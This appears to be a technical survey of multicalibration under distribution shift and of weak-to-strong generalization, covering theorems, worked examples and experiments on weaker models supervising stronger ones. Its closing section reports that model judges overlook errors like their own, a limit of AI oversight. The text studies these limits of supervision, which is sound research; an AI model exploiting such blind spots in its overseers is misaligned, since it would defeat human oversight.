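Suppose a hospital's patients match the two-group example, with true rates of 0.9 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and the model predicts 0.7 for everyone. An auditor that can't distinguish the groups finds nothing. A second hospital then adopts the model, but 90% of its patients belong to group B. The average outcome there is 0.54, so the predictions are 16 percentage points too high on average. If both hospitals treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 0.6, they treat all their patients, including the 50% at the first hospital and 90% at the second whose true risk is below 0.6.

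The second hospital's average error equals a weighted average at the first. Let $w(x)$ be how much more common a type of patient is at the second hospital than at the first, which is 0.2 for group A and 1.8 for group B. Then

$$E_{\text{new}}[y-p] = E_{\text{old}}[w\,(y-p)]$$
$$= \tfrac12(0.2)(0.2) + \tfrac12(1.8)(-0.2) = -0.16.$$

If $W$ is the largest value of $w$, then $w/W$ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a test. A model that passes this test at the first hospital with tolerance $\alpha$ has an average error of at most $W\alpha$ at the second.

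In *Universal adaptability* (2022), Kim, Kern and colleagues use this idea to estimate average outcomes in populations that the developer doesn't know in advance. The usual method estimates the weights separately for each new population. Kim, Kern and colleagues prove that a single multicalibrated predictor can do nearly as well as weighting with the best-fitting function from a chosen class. The estimate is close to correct if the class contains the true weights, but the guarantee may be of little use if the class describes the shift badly. *HappyMap* (2023) notes that tests that ignore the prediction are enough here. Ye and Li cite studies in which multicalibrated predictors performed as well as the usual method, and often better.

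The factor $W$ can make the guarantee useless. Suppose group B makes up only 0.1% of the first hospital's patients and the model is right about everyone else, whose true rate is 0.7. An audit of 10,000 patients will include about ten from group B. The standard error of their average outcome is about 0.16, so even an auditor that checks group B separately will probably miss the error of 0.2. At this hospital the error adds only 0.00004 to the squared loss. If half of the second hospital's patients are in group B, it adds 0.02 there, 500 times as much. $W$ is also 500, so a tolerance of 0.001 at the first hospital guarantees only that the average error at the second is at most 0.5. The same thing can happen without any change in the population if the audit's sample was unrepresentative.

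For the model to be multicalibrated in the new population, and not just correct on average, the original class must contain the product $wc$, suitably rescaled, for every test $c$ that should carry over. Wu, Cui and colleagues prove in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) that the model's squared loss in the new population will also be close to the lowest possible if the class satisfies a version of Globus-Harris and colleagues' condition there.

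All these results assume that cases with the same input have the same true rate in both populations. In the earlier example of patients with internal bleeding, the predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 were correct on average because half of each type took blood thinners. If every patient at a second hospital takes them, the true rates there are 0.3 and 0.9, and every prediction is too low by 0.1. No weighting of the first hospital's patients by the model's inputs could have revealed this error, but an auditor with data on blood thinners could have predicted it.

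Wu and colleagues handle such changes by letting the tests depend on the outcome as well as the input. If the class of tests contains the right weights for every population of interest, a model that passes is hard to improve in any of them by adjusting its predictions alone, for example by turning every 0.7 into 0.6. However, there may be no useful model that passes. If one of the tests is the outcome itself, even a model that predicts the true rate fails unless every outcome is certain.

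### Comparison with efficiency

Multicalibration replaces the "you" in Arbital's idea of "efficiency relative to you" with a class of tests, which makes the idea precise. In the second rain world, the 0.5 forecast is efficient relative to anyone who knows nothing about God's choices.

In the formal version, efficiency relative to one observer implies efficiency relative to another if the first observer can carry out all of the second's tests. It is not enough for the first observer to be more accurate overall.

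Arbital's definition covers any reasoning you might come up with, including an argument you first think of tomorrow. Arbital therefore recommends treating your corrections to an efficient agent as skeptically as you would an uncle's theory about General Motors' stock. A clean audit justifies this skepticism only about corrections similar to the ones it tested. If an auditor tested a lending model using only borrowers' ages and incomes, a clean result is no reason to dismiss a loan officer who knows that the local factory is about to close.

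Multicalibration also guarantees almost nothing about single cases. Arbital's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in one star, while a witness needs an average over many cases. Suppose a model gives a conjecture a 30% chance of being true, and a mathematician has just proved it. She can predict the model's error with confidence, but if the conjecture is one of a million cases, correcting it changes the average residual by less than a millionth. Roth and colleagues discuss a person named Kasey who wants to know whether a model's prediction for him is right, and they answer that they can say nothing about his true probability.

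Arbital separately defines instrumental efficiency, which concerns choices of action. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it uses. An agent can predict accurately without meeting this standard. Suppose a chess program estimates a 60% chance of winning and wins 60% of such games. It may still be overlooking moves that would raise its chances to 80%, and an audit of its forecasts wouldn't reveal this, because the outcomes come only from the moves it played. In a similar example from Arbital, a company's share price often rises when it fires a chief executive whom many traders already considered a mistake. The earlier price may have been an accurate forecast for a badly run company.

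A clean audit is more useful to people who make their own decisions from the model's forecasts. Gopalan and Hu explain that if a forecast is calibrated and you have no other information, the best policy is to act as if it were the true probability. This works for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. But if the model recommends a medical treatment, its forecasts for patients who received that treatment can be perfectly calibrated even though another treatment would have worked better. To find out, someone has to compare those patients with similar patients who received the other treatment.

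## How can a student outperform the weaker model that taught it?

A weaker model can also teach a stronger one by labeling its training data. The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher, even though the labels contain the teacher's mistakes. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. They have proposed several explanations, which differ mainly in what prevents the student from copying its teacher exactly.

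### The 2023 experiment

The name comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they let a small language model stand in for the people. For each task they took three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
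2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the highest performance one could hope for.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

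The largest student was GPT-4, and the models' training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, students typically recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. In chess, where the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle, students recovered over 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. For a given teacher, the share recovered fell as the student got larger. In reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot answers people will prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

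The language tasks may have been easy because the students already knew how to do them. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many of these tasks as they did after fine-tuning. If so, the teacher's labels mostly need to show which task is wanted. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make the method look better than it is, because the models learned from text that included examples of human-level performance, and superhuman skills might be harder to draw out.

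The students must have copied some of their teachers' mistakes, because they agreed with the teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 in reward modelling, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

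Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. On language tasks, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but it slightly hurt smaller students. Having each model teach a somewhat larger one helped with chess, but did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modelling.

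### The misfit theorem

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) explains geometrically how a student can outperform its teacher when the predictions are numerical. Let $w(x)$ be the teacher's prediction, $p(x)$ the student's and $p^*(x)$ the true value. The student $p$ is the function in some class $V$ with the smallest mean squared distance from $w$. This distance is called the misfit.

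Suppose that $V$ is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and that it contains the truth. Then

$$E[(p-p^*)^2] \le E[(w-p^*)^2] - E[(p-w)^2].$$

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, which is how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's.

To prove this, think of the student as the point in $V$ closest to the teacher. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the function $p + \theta(p^* - p)$ is a weighted average of the student and the truth, so it also lies in $V$ and can't be closer to the teacher than $p$ is:

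$$E[(w-p)^2] \le E[(w-p)^2] - 2\theta\,E[(w-p)(p^*-p)] + \theta^2 E[(p^*-p)^2].$$

Cancel the common term, divide by $\theta$ and let $\theta$ shrink to zero. What remains is

$$E[(w-p)(p^*-p)] \le 0.$$

Geometrically, the lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle or a wider one. Now expand the teacher's error around the student:

$$E[(w-p^*)^2] = E[(w-p)^2] + E[(p-p^*)^2] - 2E[(w-p)(p^*-p)].$$

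The last term, with its minus sign, is never negative, and dropping it gives the theorem.

If $V$ contains all linear functions of some fixed features, $\theta$ can also be negative, which forces the average product to be exactly zero, so the gain equals the misfit. This case matters in practice because people often adapt a large model by retraining only its last, linear layer. Charikar and colleagues report that gain and misfit matched almost exactly in their simulations, but in the simulation where the student's class contained the truth, the algebra guarantees this apart from sampling and training error.

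### An example with two features

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be independent features, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance. The true rate is $0.5 + 0.3e_1$, so $e_2$ is irrelevant. The teacher gives too little weight to $e_1$ and some weight to $e_2$, predicting $0.5 + 0.2e_1 + 0.1e_2$. The student can use only $e_1$, so the closest it can get to the teacher's prediction is $0.5 + 0.2e_1$.

| $e_1$, $e_2$ | +1, +1 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | −1, −1 | Average |
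|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Teacher | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Student | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |
| Teacher's squared error | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Misfit | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Student's squared error | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The student's error is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, half of the teacher's. It dropped the teacher's mistake about $e_2$ because it had no way to express it, but it inherited the mistake about $e_1$. More labels from this teacher wouldn't fix that. (Whether the teacher could find the remaining error is a separate question.)

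The student does better than the teacher only on average. In the first and last columns, the teacher is exactly right and the student is worse. The improvement also doesn't show up in yes-or-no answers, since both models answer "yes" whenever $e_1$ is +1 and are right 80% of the time. Burns and colleagues mostly measured accuracy, so the theorem doesn't directly explain their results even where its assumptions hold.

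If the student can also use $e_2$, it matches the teacher perfectly. The misfit is zero and the error is 0.02, so the student does no better than the teacher, although its class is richer than before. In this theorem, a student benefits when it can express the truth but not the teacher's mistakes, and a larger class helps it express the truth but doesn't help it avoid the mistakes.

The assumption about the truth matters just as much. Suppose the true rate is $0.5 + 0.2e_1 + 0.1e_2$, exactly what the teacher predicts, and the student can again use only $e_1$. The misfit is still 0.01, but now it is entirely the student's error. Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal when the better model taught the worse one. Disagreement with the teacher is therefore evidence of improvement only if there is an independent reason to think the student can represent the truth.

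They also prove a version that allows for finite data and a true function outside the class, but it has extra error terms. One is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the squared error of the best function in the class. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.01, which is as large as the whole gain in the example. The other terms shrink with the fourth root of the number of labelled cases, so halving them takes 16 times as many cases.

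The match was looser on real data. In one test, a model that predicts how readily molecules dissolve in fat learned separately from each of eight smaller models. Every student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than its teacher's error minus the misfit, on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2. The teacher with the smallest error minus misfit still produced the best student, and Charikar and colleagues suggest using this difference to choose among students. But computing it requires correct labels to measure the teacher's true error, and anyone who has those labels could test the students directly.

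### From squared error to cross-entropy

Classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy, which is the expected log loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to this case. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(q\,\|\,r) = q\ln\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r},$$

which is the extra log loss a forecaster should expect from reporting $r$ when the true rate is $q$. If the student's class is convex and contains the truth, then

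$$E[D(p^*\|\,p)] \le E[D(p^*\|\,w)] - E[D(p\,\|\,w)].$$

However, the right-angle argument works only if the student minimizes $E[D(p\,\|\,w)]$, where its own prediction $p$ comes first. Ordinary training minimizes $E[D(w\,\|\,p)]$, which treats the teacher's label $w$ as if it were the truth. These objectives differ because the divergence isn't symmetric.

In the two-feature example, when $e_1$ is +1, the teacher gives 0.8 half of the time and 0.6 the other half. Ordinary training gives the average, 0.7, while reversed training averages the log-odds, which gives about 0.71.

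| | Ordinary direction | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's divergence from the truth | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Misfit, as measured in training | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Teacher's divergence minus misfit | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Student's divergence from the truth | 0.026 | 0.021 |

Both students beat the teacher, but only the reversed one satisfies the inequality.

Convexity is also a problem, because the average of two logistic regressions usually isn't a logistic regression. Mulgund and Pabbaraju solve this with a student that outputs a weighted average of $k$ logistic regressions, which adds an error term proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. In their experiments, $k$ was 100 and GPT-2 taught three larger models of the same family on four language datasets. Larger students had higher misfit and lower loss on new cases. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, whereas under the theorem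 it should be at least as large. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this gap to students that could not represent the truth, since the students had a sizable loss even when trained on correct labels.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, do without both convexity and the assumption that the class contains the truth. They treat the teacher as random, since a different training sample would have produced a different one. Let $\bar w$ be the average of all the teachers that could have led to the same student. For squared error, the student's expected error is at most the teacher's minus the misfit, plus

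$$2\sqrt{E[(p-p^*)^2]}\,\sqrt{E[(p-\bar w)^2]}.$$

This extra term vanishes if the student matches the average teacher. Suppose that in the example the teacher's weight on $e_2$ is as likely to be −0.1 as +0.1, depending on its sample. The student is $0.5 + 0.2e_1$ either way, which is also the average teacher, so the gain is the full 0.01. But if every sample gives +0.1, all the teachers make the same mistake and averaging can't remove it. The extra term is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the bound on the student's error is 0.03, which is higher than the teacher's actual error of 0.02. The student's actual error is still 0.01, but the bound is too loose to show the improvement.

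Xu and colleagues found that students trained on several teachers averaged together had a lower loss than students trained on a single teacher. They also tried reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of teacher and student in the usual training loss. Reverse cross-entropy equals Mulgund and Pabbaraju's reversed divergence plus the entropy of the student's predictions, so minimizing it pushes those predictions toward 0 or 1. It gave higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy for all six pairs of models on one reward-modelling dataset, but lower accuracy for five of the six on another. Using both losses together did best on both datasets.

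### When copying a mistake causes others

The misfit theorem takes the student's class as given and doesn't explain why a large pretrained model, which could presumably represent its teacher's mistakes, wouldn't learn them. A rival explanation, from *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), is that the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making more errors elsewhere.

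The paper's main example is a teacher that labels film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible", and leaves the rest unlabelled. This crude rule wrongly labels "an incredible waste of two hours" positive. A student that understands the sentence tends to give the same answer to its paraphrases, some of which the teacher labels correctly. If the student copied the mistake, it would therefore tend to disagree with those correct labels.

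The formal version has two ingredients. The student must be robust, meaning that it gives a case the same label as its neighbors, such as paraphrases. The data must also expand: if the student is robustly right about some share of the cases that the teacher labelled correctly, the neighbors of those cases must make up more than $c$ times that share of the mislabelled ones. Let $\alpha < \tfrac12$ be the teacher's error rate and $d$ the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher. For a fully robust student, and under some further conditions, the student's error rate is at most

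$$d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac32 c\right).$$

If $\alpha$ and $d$ are both 10% and $c$ is 0.9, the bound is 6.5%, so the student must be better than the teacher. Without expansion, we could conclude only that the student's error rate is at most 20%.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a linear classifier trained on a pretrained language model's representation. For negative reviews containing the key words, they estimated $c$ at 0.85. The teacher was wrong on 11% of these reviews and the student on at most 4%, over five training runs. For positive reviews, they estimated $c$ at only 0.50, and the student's error rate reached 35%, slightly above the teacher's 33%. The true values of $c$ may be lower, because finding the least favorable set of reviews is computationally intractable and they sampled candidates instead. The student also did much better than chance on reviews the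 teacher had left unlabelled, a case the misfit theorem doesn't cover.

A student that only counts words would put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and copy the teacher completely, like the student that could use $e_2$. The two explanations agree on this. They differ on what keeps a large student from copying its teacher's mistakes, and the results of Burns and colleagues favor Lang and colleagues' explanation. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to imitate them. If students failed to copy their teachers only because their class was too small, larger students should have agreed with the mistakes more often.

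### Stopping early

Burns and colleagues expected that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to match its teacher would copy it perfectly. A student that stops training early may avoid this, because it learns some things faster than others. Suppose the student in the example can use both features but learns $e_1$ a hundred times as fast as $e_2$. By the time it has learned 99% of the teacher's weight on $e_1$, it has learned less than 5% of the weight on $e_2$, and its squared error is 0.0104, almost as low as if it couldn't use $e_2$ at all. If it keeps training, its error rises to the teacher's 0.02. If $e_2$ were the faster feature, stopping at the same point would leave an error of about 0.094, far worse than the teacher's.

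In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed that a student trained with early stopping can outperform its teacher without pretraining. The teacher and student are both networks whose first layer is random and never changes, and the student's only advantage is that it is wider.

They also prove a limit on the gain, which a short calculation explains. If the true function is scaled to have mean square 1, and the teacher is the best network of its width, with squared error $L$, then the teacher's output is the true function multiplied by $1 - L$, plus an unrelated pattern with mean square $L(1-L)$. A student that filters out the whole pattern still outputs the true function multiplied by $1 - L$, so its squared error is $L^2$. A teacher with an error of 0.1 can therefore produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best.

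*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that stopping the student's training at the right time reaches this limit, up to a constant factor, when the true function has a single level of complexity. The paper's formulas approximate the errors of very wide networks at every stopping time and closely match simulations. If training never stops, the student ends up with the teacher's error. When the true function mixes simple and complicated parts, the parts may need different stopping times, and the gain can be smaller.

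The limit of $L^2$ depends on the teacher being the best possible one of its size. A student can improve more on a teacher whose errors come from noise in a limited training sample. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves this for students that use a penalty on large weights instead of early stopping. Such a student's error can shrink at the best possible rate as data grows, even in some cases where the noise in the teacher's predictions doesn't shrink at all. Wu and Sahai had earlier found conditions under which a student classifier becomes almost perfect even though its teacher's labels are close to random guessing. Their student has inputs better suited to the task than the teacher's.

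### Penalties, trained features and equally capable students

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) drops the assumption that the teacher is optimally trained and examines how the teacher's training affects the result. Teacher and student both use ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The teacher's best penalty in this setting is the variance of the label noise times the number of input variables per training case. With a noise variance of 0.5 and two training cases per input variable, that is 0.25. If the teacher's penalty is 0.25 or more, no student trained the same way can beat it. If the penalty is lower, the teacher has fitted some noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can outperform it by removing part of that noise.

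A student with more labelled cases than inputs will outperform its teacher with any small enough penalty. With fewer cases than inputs, the penalty must fall within a middle range, and for some teachers no penalty works. A student can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher if its penalty weights the inputs differently, in a way that fits the true relationship between inputs and outputs.

Most of these results keep the features fixed and train only the last layer, but fine-tuning usually changes the features too. Moniri and Hassani also analyze a student that learns an easy, task-specific feature from its teacher while keeping a harder feature from pretraining that the teacher could not learn. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), the student is a nonlinear image network that learns its own features from a linear teacher's labels. The student in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*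 (2026) also trains its features and relies on its prior knowledge when it queries the teacher.

A student can outperform its teacher without being a stronger model. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) give the teacher and student the same input variables and training rule, with no penalty or early stopping. Both are linear regressions that choose the smallest weights fitting their data. The student can do better if the teacher labels fewer cases for it than there are input variables, because the student then lacks the information to reconstruct the teacher.

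When a student with $n$ input variables trains on $m$ labelled cases, it keeps only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in an $m$-dimensional space. If all inputs vary equally, the student loses the same share of signal and error, so it gains nothing. If some inputs vary much more than others, it keeps more of what the teacher learned about the inputs that vary most, which can filter out more error than signal. When the variances fall off gradually, the student improves on the teacher if $m$ is any fixed fraction of $n$. When they fall off more steeply, it improves only if $m$ exceeds a threshold. Once $m$ reaches $n$, the student copies the teacher exactly.

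More labels from the teacher can therefore make the student worse. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a large 2025 study of language models that found the same pattern. Beyond some number of teacher-labelled examples, the student's advantage over its teacher shrank toward zero, even when the student was much larger.

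## Can a weak teacher find the errors its student still makes?

A weak teacher can help find its student's remaining errors if someone supplies true outcomes, but its own labels are usually a poor standard for checking the student. The auditing results above assume that the auditor knows the outcomes of some past cases. People use weak-to-strong training because they lack such outcomes and have only the teacher's labels. An auditor could treat those labels as outcomes and search for witnesses, but using the witnesses to move the student toward its teacher would make it worse under the assumptions of the misfit theorem.

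### Moving the student toward its teacher

Charikar and colleagues remark that under their assumptions, any misfit is in the right direction, since training takes the student from the teacher's position toward the truth. What follows is a deduction from their proof, not a result that they state. Their proof shows that if the student's class is convex and contains the truth,

$$E[(p^*-p)(w-p)] \le 0,$$

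where $w$ is the teacher's prediction, $p$ the student's and $p^*$ the true rate. Now move the student a fraction $\theta$ of the way toward the teacher. Its squared error becomes

$$E[(p-p^*)^2] - 2\theta\,E[(p^*-p)(w-p)] + \theta^2E[(w-p)^2]$$
$$\ge E[(p-p^*)^2] + \theta^2\,E[(w-p)^2].$$

Any move toward the teacher therefore raises the error by at least $\theta^2$ times the misfit. In auditing terms, the average product of the test $c = w - p$ and the true residual is zero or negative, so $c$ is never a witness in the teacher's direction.

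If the class contains all linear functions of some features, the average product of the disagreement $w - p$ and any function in the class is exactly zero. The student's remaining error, $p^* - p$, is a function in the class. An audit against the teacher's labels will therefore not detect this error, however many labels the teacher provides.

For other convex classes the average can be negative, and moving the student's predictions slightly away from the teacher's would then lower the error. Suppose the true rate is $0.5 + 0.3e_1$ and the teacher predicts $0.5 + 0.2e_1 + 0.1e_2$, as in the earlier example, but the student must give $e_1$ a weight of at least 0.25. The student chooses 0.25, and its squared error is 0.0025. Moving its predictions away from the teacher's by a fifth of the distance between them lowers the error to 0.002. The auditor needs outcomes to know how far to move the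 predictions, because the proof gives only the sign of the average.

### An audit of the two-feature student

In the original example, the student can give $e_1$ any weight and learns $0.5 + 0.2e_1$. Its remaining error is $0.1e_1$, while its disagreement with the teacher is $0.1e_2$. An auditor can test the student with either feature, against either the teacher's labels or true outcomes.

| Labels | Test | Average product with the residual | Student's squared error after correction |
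|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | $e_1$ | 0 | 0.01 (no correction) |
| Teacher's | $e_2$ | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| True outcomes | $e_1$ | 0.1 | 0 |
| True outcomes | $e_2$ | 0 | 0.01 (no correction) |

When the auditor uses the teacher's labels, it misses the student's real error and reports a false one. Correcting the student for this false error makes its predictions match the teacher's again and doubles its squared error.

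A loss predictor trained on the teacher's labels fails in the same way. It predicts a squared loss of 0.17 where the teacher is more confident than the student and 0.25 where the teacher is less confident, while the student's self-estimate is 0.21 everywhere. The predictor's advantage over the self-estimate is 0.0016 when measured against the teacher's labels. But the student's real expected loss is 0.17 in every case, so the advantage against true outcomes is −0.0016.

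*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes the corresponding problem with unreliable annotators. If they report more positive cases than a model predicts, either the model's predictions are too low or the annotators report too many positives. Recalibrating the model to agree with the annotators can make its true calibration worse.

In this example, an auditor with true outcomes could find the student's error using only the student's predictions as features. The student predicts 0.7 when the true rate is 0.8, and 0.3 when it is 0.2. The teacher's predictions are also useful once outcomes are available. Adding 40% of the teacher's distance from 0.5 to the student's prediction gives $0.5 + 0.28e_1 + 0.04e_2$, which has a squared error of only 0.002.

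Even with outcomes, the disagreement between the teacher and student would not reveal the student's error here. Reconcile, which looks for errors only where two models disagree, would correct the teacher's mistake about $e_2$ and then stop because the models would agree, even though both would still give $e_1$ too little weight.

Outcomes can't make up for missing features, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners. But without outcomes, an auditor that finds a pattern in the disagreements between student and teacher can't tell which one is wrong.

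### When the student cannot represent the truth

The conclusion reverses if the teacher's prediction, $0.5 + 0.2e_1 + 0.1e_2$, is the true rate. The disagreement then reflects a real error in the student, and moving the student's predictions all the way to the teacher's lowers the student's squared error from 0.01 to zero.

The teacher, the student and every unlabelled case are the same as before, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two situations. A single test on true outcomes can, because the average product of $e_2$ and the residual is 0 in the original example and 0.1 in this one. With 400 outcomes, the standard error of that average is about 0.02.

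*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general version for students that are linear in their training labels. In its example, two worlds contain the same teachers, students and unlabelled data, but learning from one of the teachers lowers the squared error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other. Any procedure that judges without outcomes whether the student has improved on its teacher will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

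Real students often seem to be somewhere in between. The algebra behind the misfit theorem implies that

$$E[(p^*-p)(w-p)] = \tfrac12\big[\text{student's error} - (\text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit})\big],$$

so it is possible to work out the average product from published errors. Charikar and colleagues report these errors for three sets of molecular data with eight teachers each. In all 24 combinations, the average product is positive. On the fat-solubility data, it lies between 0.02 and 0.09, which is small next to the students' errors. On another set it is between 0.6 and 1.7, with student errors of 1.4 to 3.4.

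Moving the predictions of each of these students slightly back toward the teacher's would therefore have improved them on average over the test data. The deduction is still valid, but its assumptions don't hold in these cases. The students probably could not represent the true values exactly, and they learned from limited data. Stopping training early can also violate the assumptions, since some of a student's disagreement with the teacher may come from things the student has not yet learned.

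Disagreement with the teacher is therefore not, by default, evidence for or against the student. An auditor with a few outcomes can measure the average product directly to find out which way to move.

### Which errors does a student inherit?

For a linear class, the student inherits the teacher's errors exactly wherever the class can express them. If $c$ is any test in the class, then $E[c\,(w-p)] = 0$, and therefore

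$$E[c\,(y-p)] = E[c\,(y-w)].$$

Every such witness against the teacher is also a witness of the same size against the student. In the example, the test $e_1$ has an average product of 0.1 with each model's residuals. A record of the teacher's past mistakes is therefore useful for auditing the student if it includes true outcomes and covers the same kinds of cases.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds similar one-to-one inheritance in linear regression with many features. The student copies the teacher's error on the patterns the student learns and filters out some of the teacher's other error. What the teacher ignores also limits the student. If the teacher in the example ignored $e_1$ and predicted $0.5 + 0.1e_2$, the student would learn to predict 0.5 for everyone. Its squared error would be 0.09, even though it had the feature needed for perfect predictions. *Does Weak-to-strong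 Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that the student's error also depends on whether groups appear in the same proportions in the teacher's and student's training data.

For students in general, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a bound on inherited miscalibration. For yes-or-no outcomes, it says that the calibration errors of teacher and student differ by at most

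$$\sqrt{1 - e^{-D}},$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence between their predictions. A student that copies its teacher closely would then have nearly the same calibration error.

The bound cannot be correct as stated, because ordinary calibration error can jump when predictions barely change. Suppose half of all cases have a true rate of 1, the other half have a true rate of 0, and the teacher predicts 0.5 for every case. The teacher is perfectly calibrated. A student that predicts 0.51 for the first half and 0.49 for the second is slightly closer to the truth, but its calibration error is 0.49. The divergence between teacher and student is 0.0002, so the bound would allow a calibration error of at most 0.014.

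A more limited statement does hold. For any fixed test $c$ that depends only on the input,

$$\big|E[c\,(y-p)] - E[c\,(y-w)]\big| \le E|w-p| \le \sqrt{\text{misfit}}.$$

If the misfit is 0.0001 and membership in some group is a witness of size 0.1 against the teacher, then the same membership is a witness of size at least 0.09 against the student. The counterexample doesn't contradict this, because a test that separates the counterexample's two halves is already a witness against the teacher.

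Yao and colleagues also trained small language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to predict which of two answers people preferred for harmlessness, using 4,000 examples for each stage. Larger students tended to have larger calibration errors. As the teachers became more capable, the students' calibration error first fell and then rose. The researchers think this may reflect a trade-off between the teacher's calibration and how closely the student imitates the teacher. The pattern suggests that a more accurate teacher is not enough to produce a well-calibrated student.

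### How often do teachers and students share errors?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how much more often two models give the same answers than would be expected from their accuracy. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely. The researchers tested 12 teacher-student pairs on 15 language tasks, with teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Students tended to improve more when they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy, so much of the raw correlation reflects how accurate the models were to begin with.

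The average accuracies were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also used everything the teacher knew | 89.2% |

The last two rows suggest that the teacher could correctly answer about 3% of the questions that the student could not learn to answer from correct labels. The student trained on the teacher's labels got only 42.2% of these questions right. The teacher could have found the student's errors on the rest, because its own labels there were correct. On questions where the teacher was wrong but a student trained on correct labels was right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time. This student disagreed with its teacher in both groups, and one needs the correct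 answers to tell which disagreements were the student's mistakes.

In the same work, nine models judged other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge that relies only on its own knowledge will tend to overlook the errors it would have made itself.

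The researchers also compared 130 models from 2024 or earlier on two sets of questions, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is worrying if one leading model is used to check another, but it doesn't show that strong models' errors increasingly resemble those of much weaker ones. Incorrect answer keys could explain part of the trend, because accurate models tend to agree with one another when the official answer is wrong.

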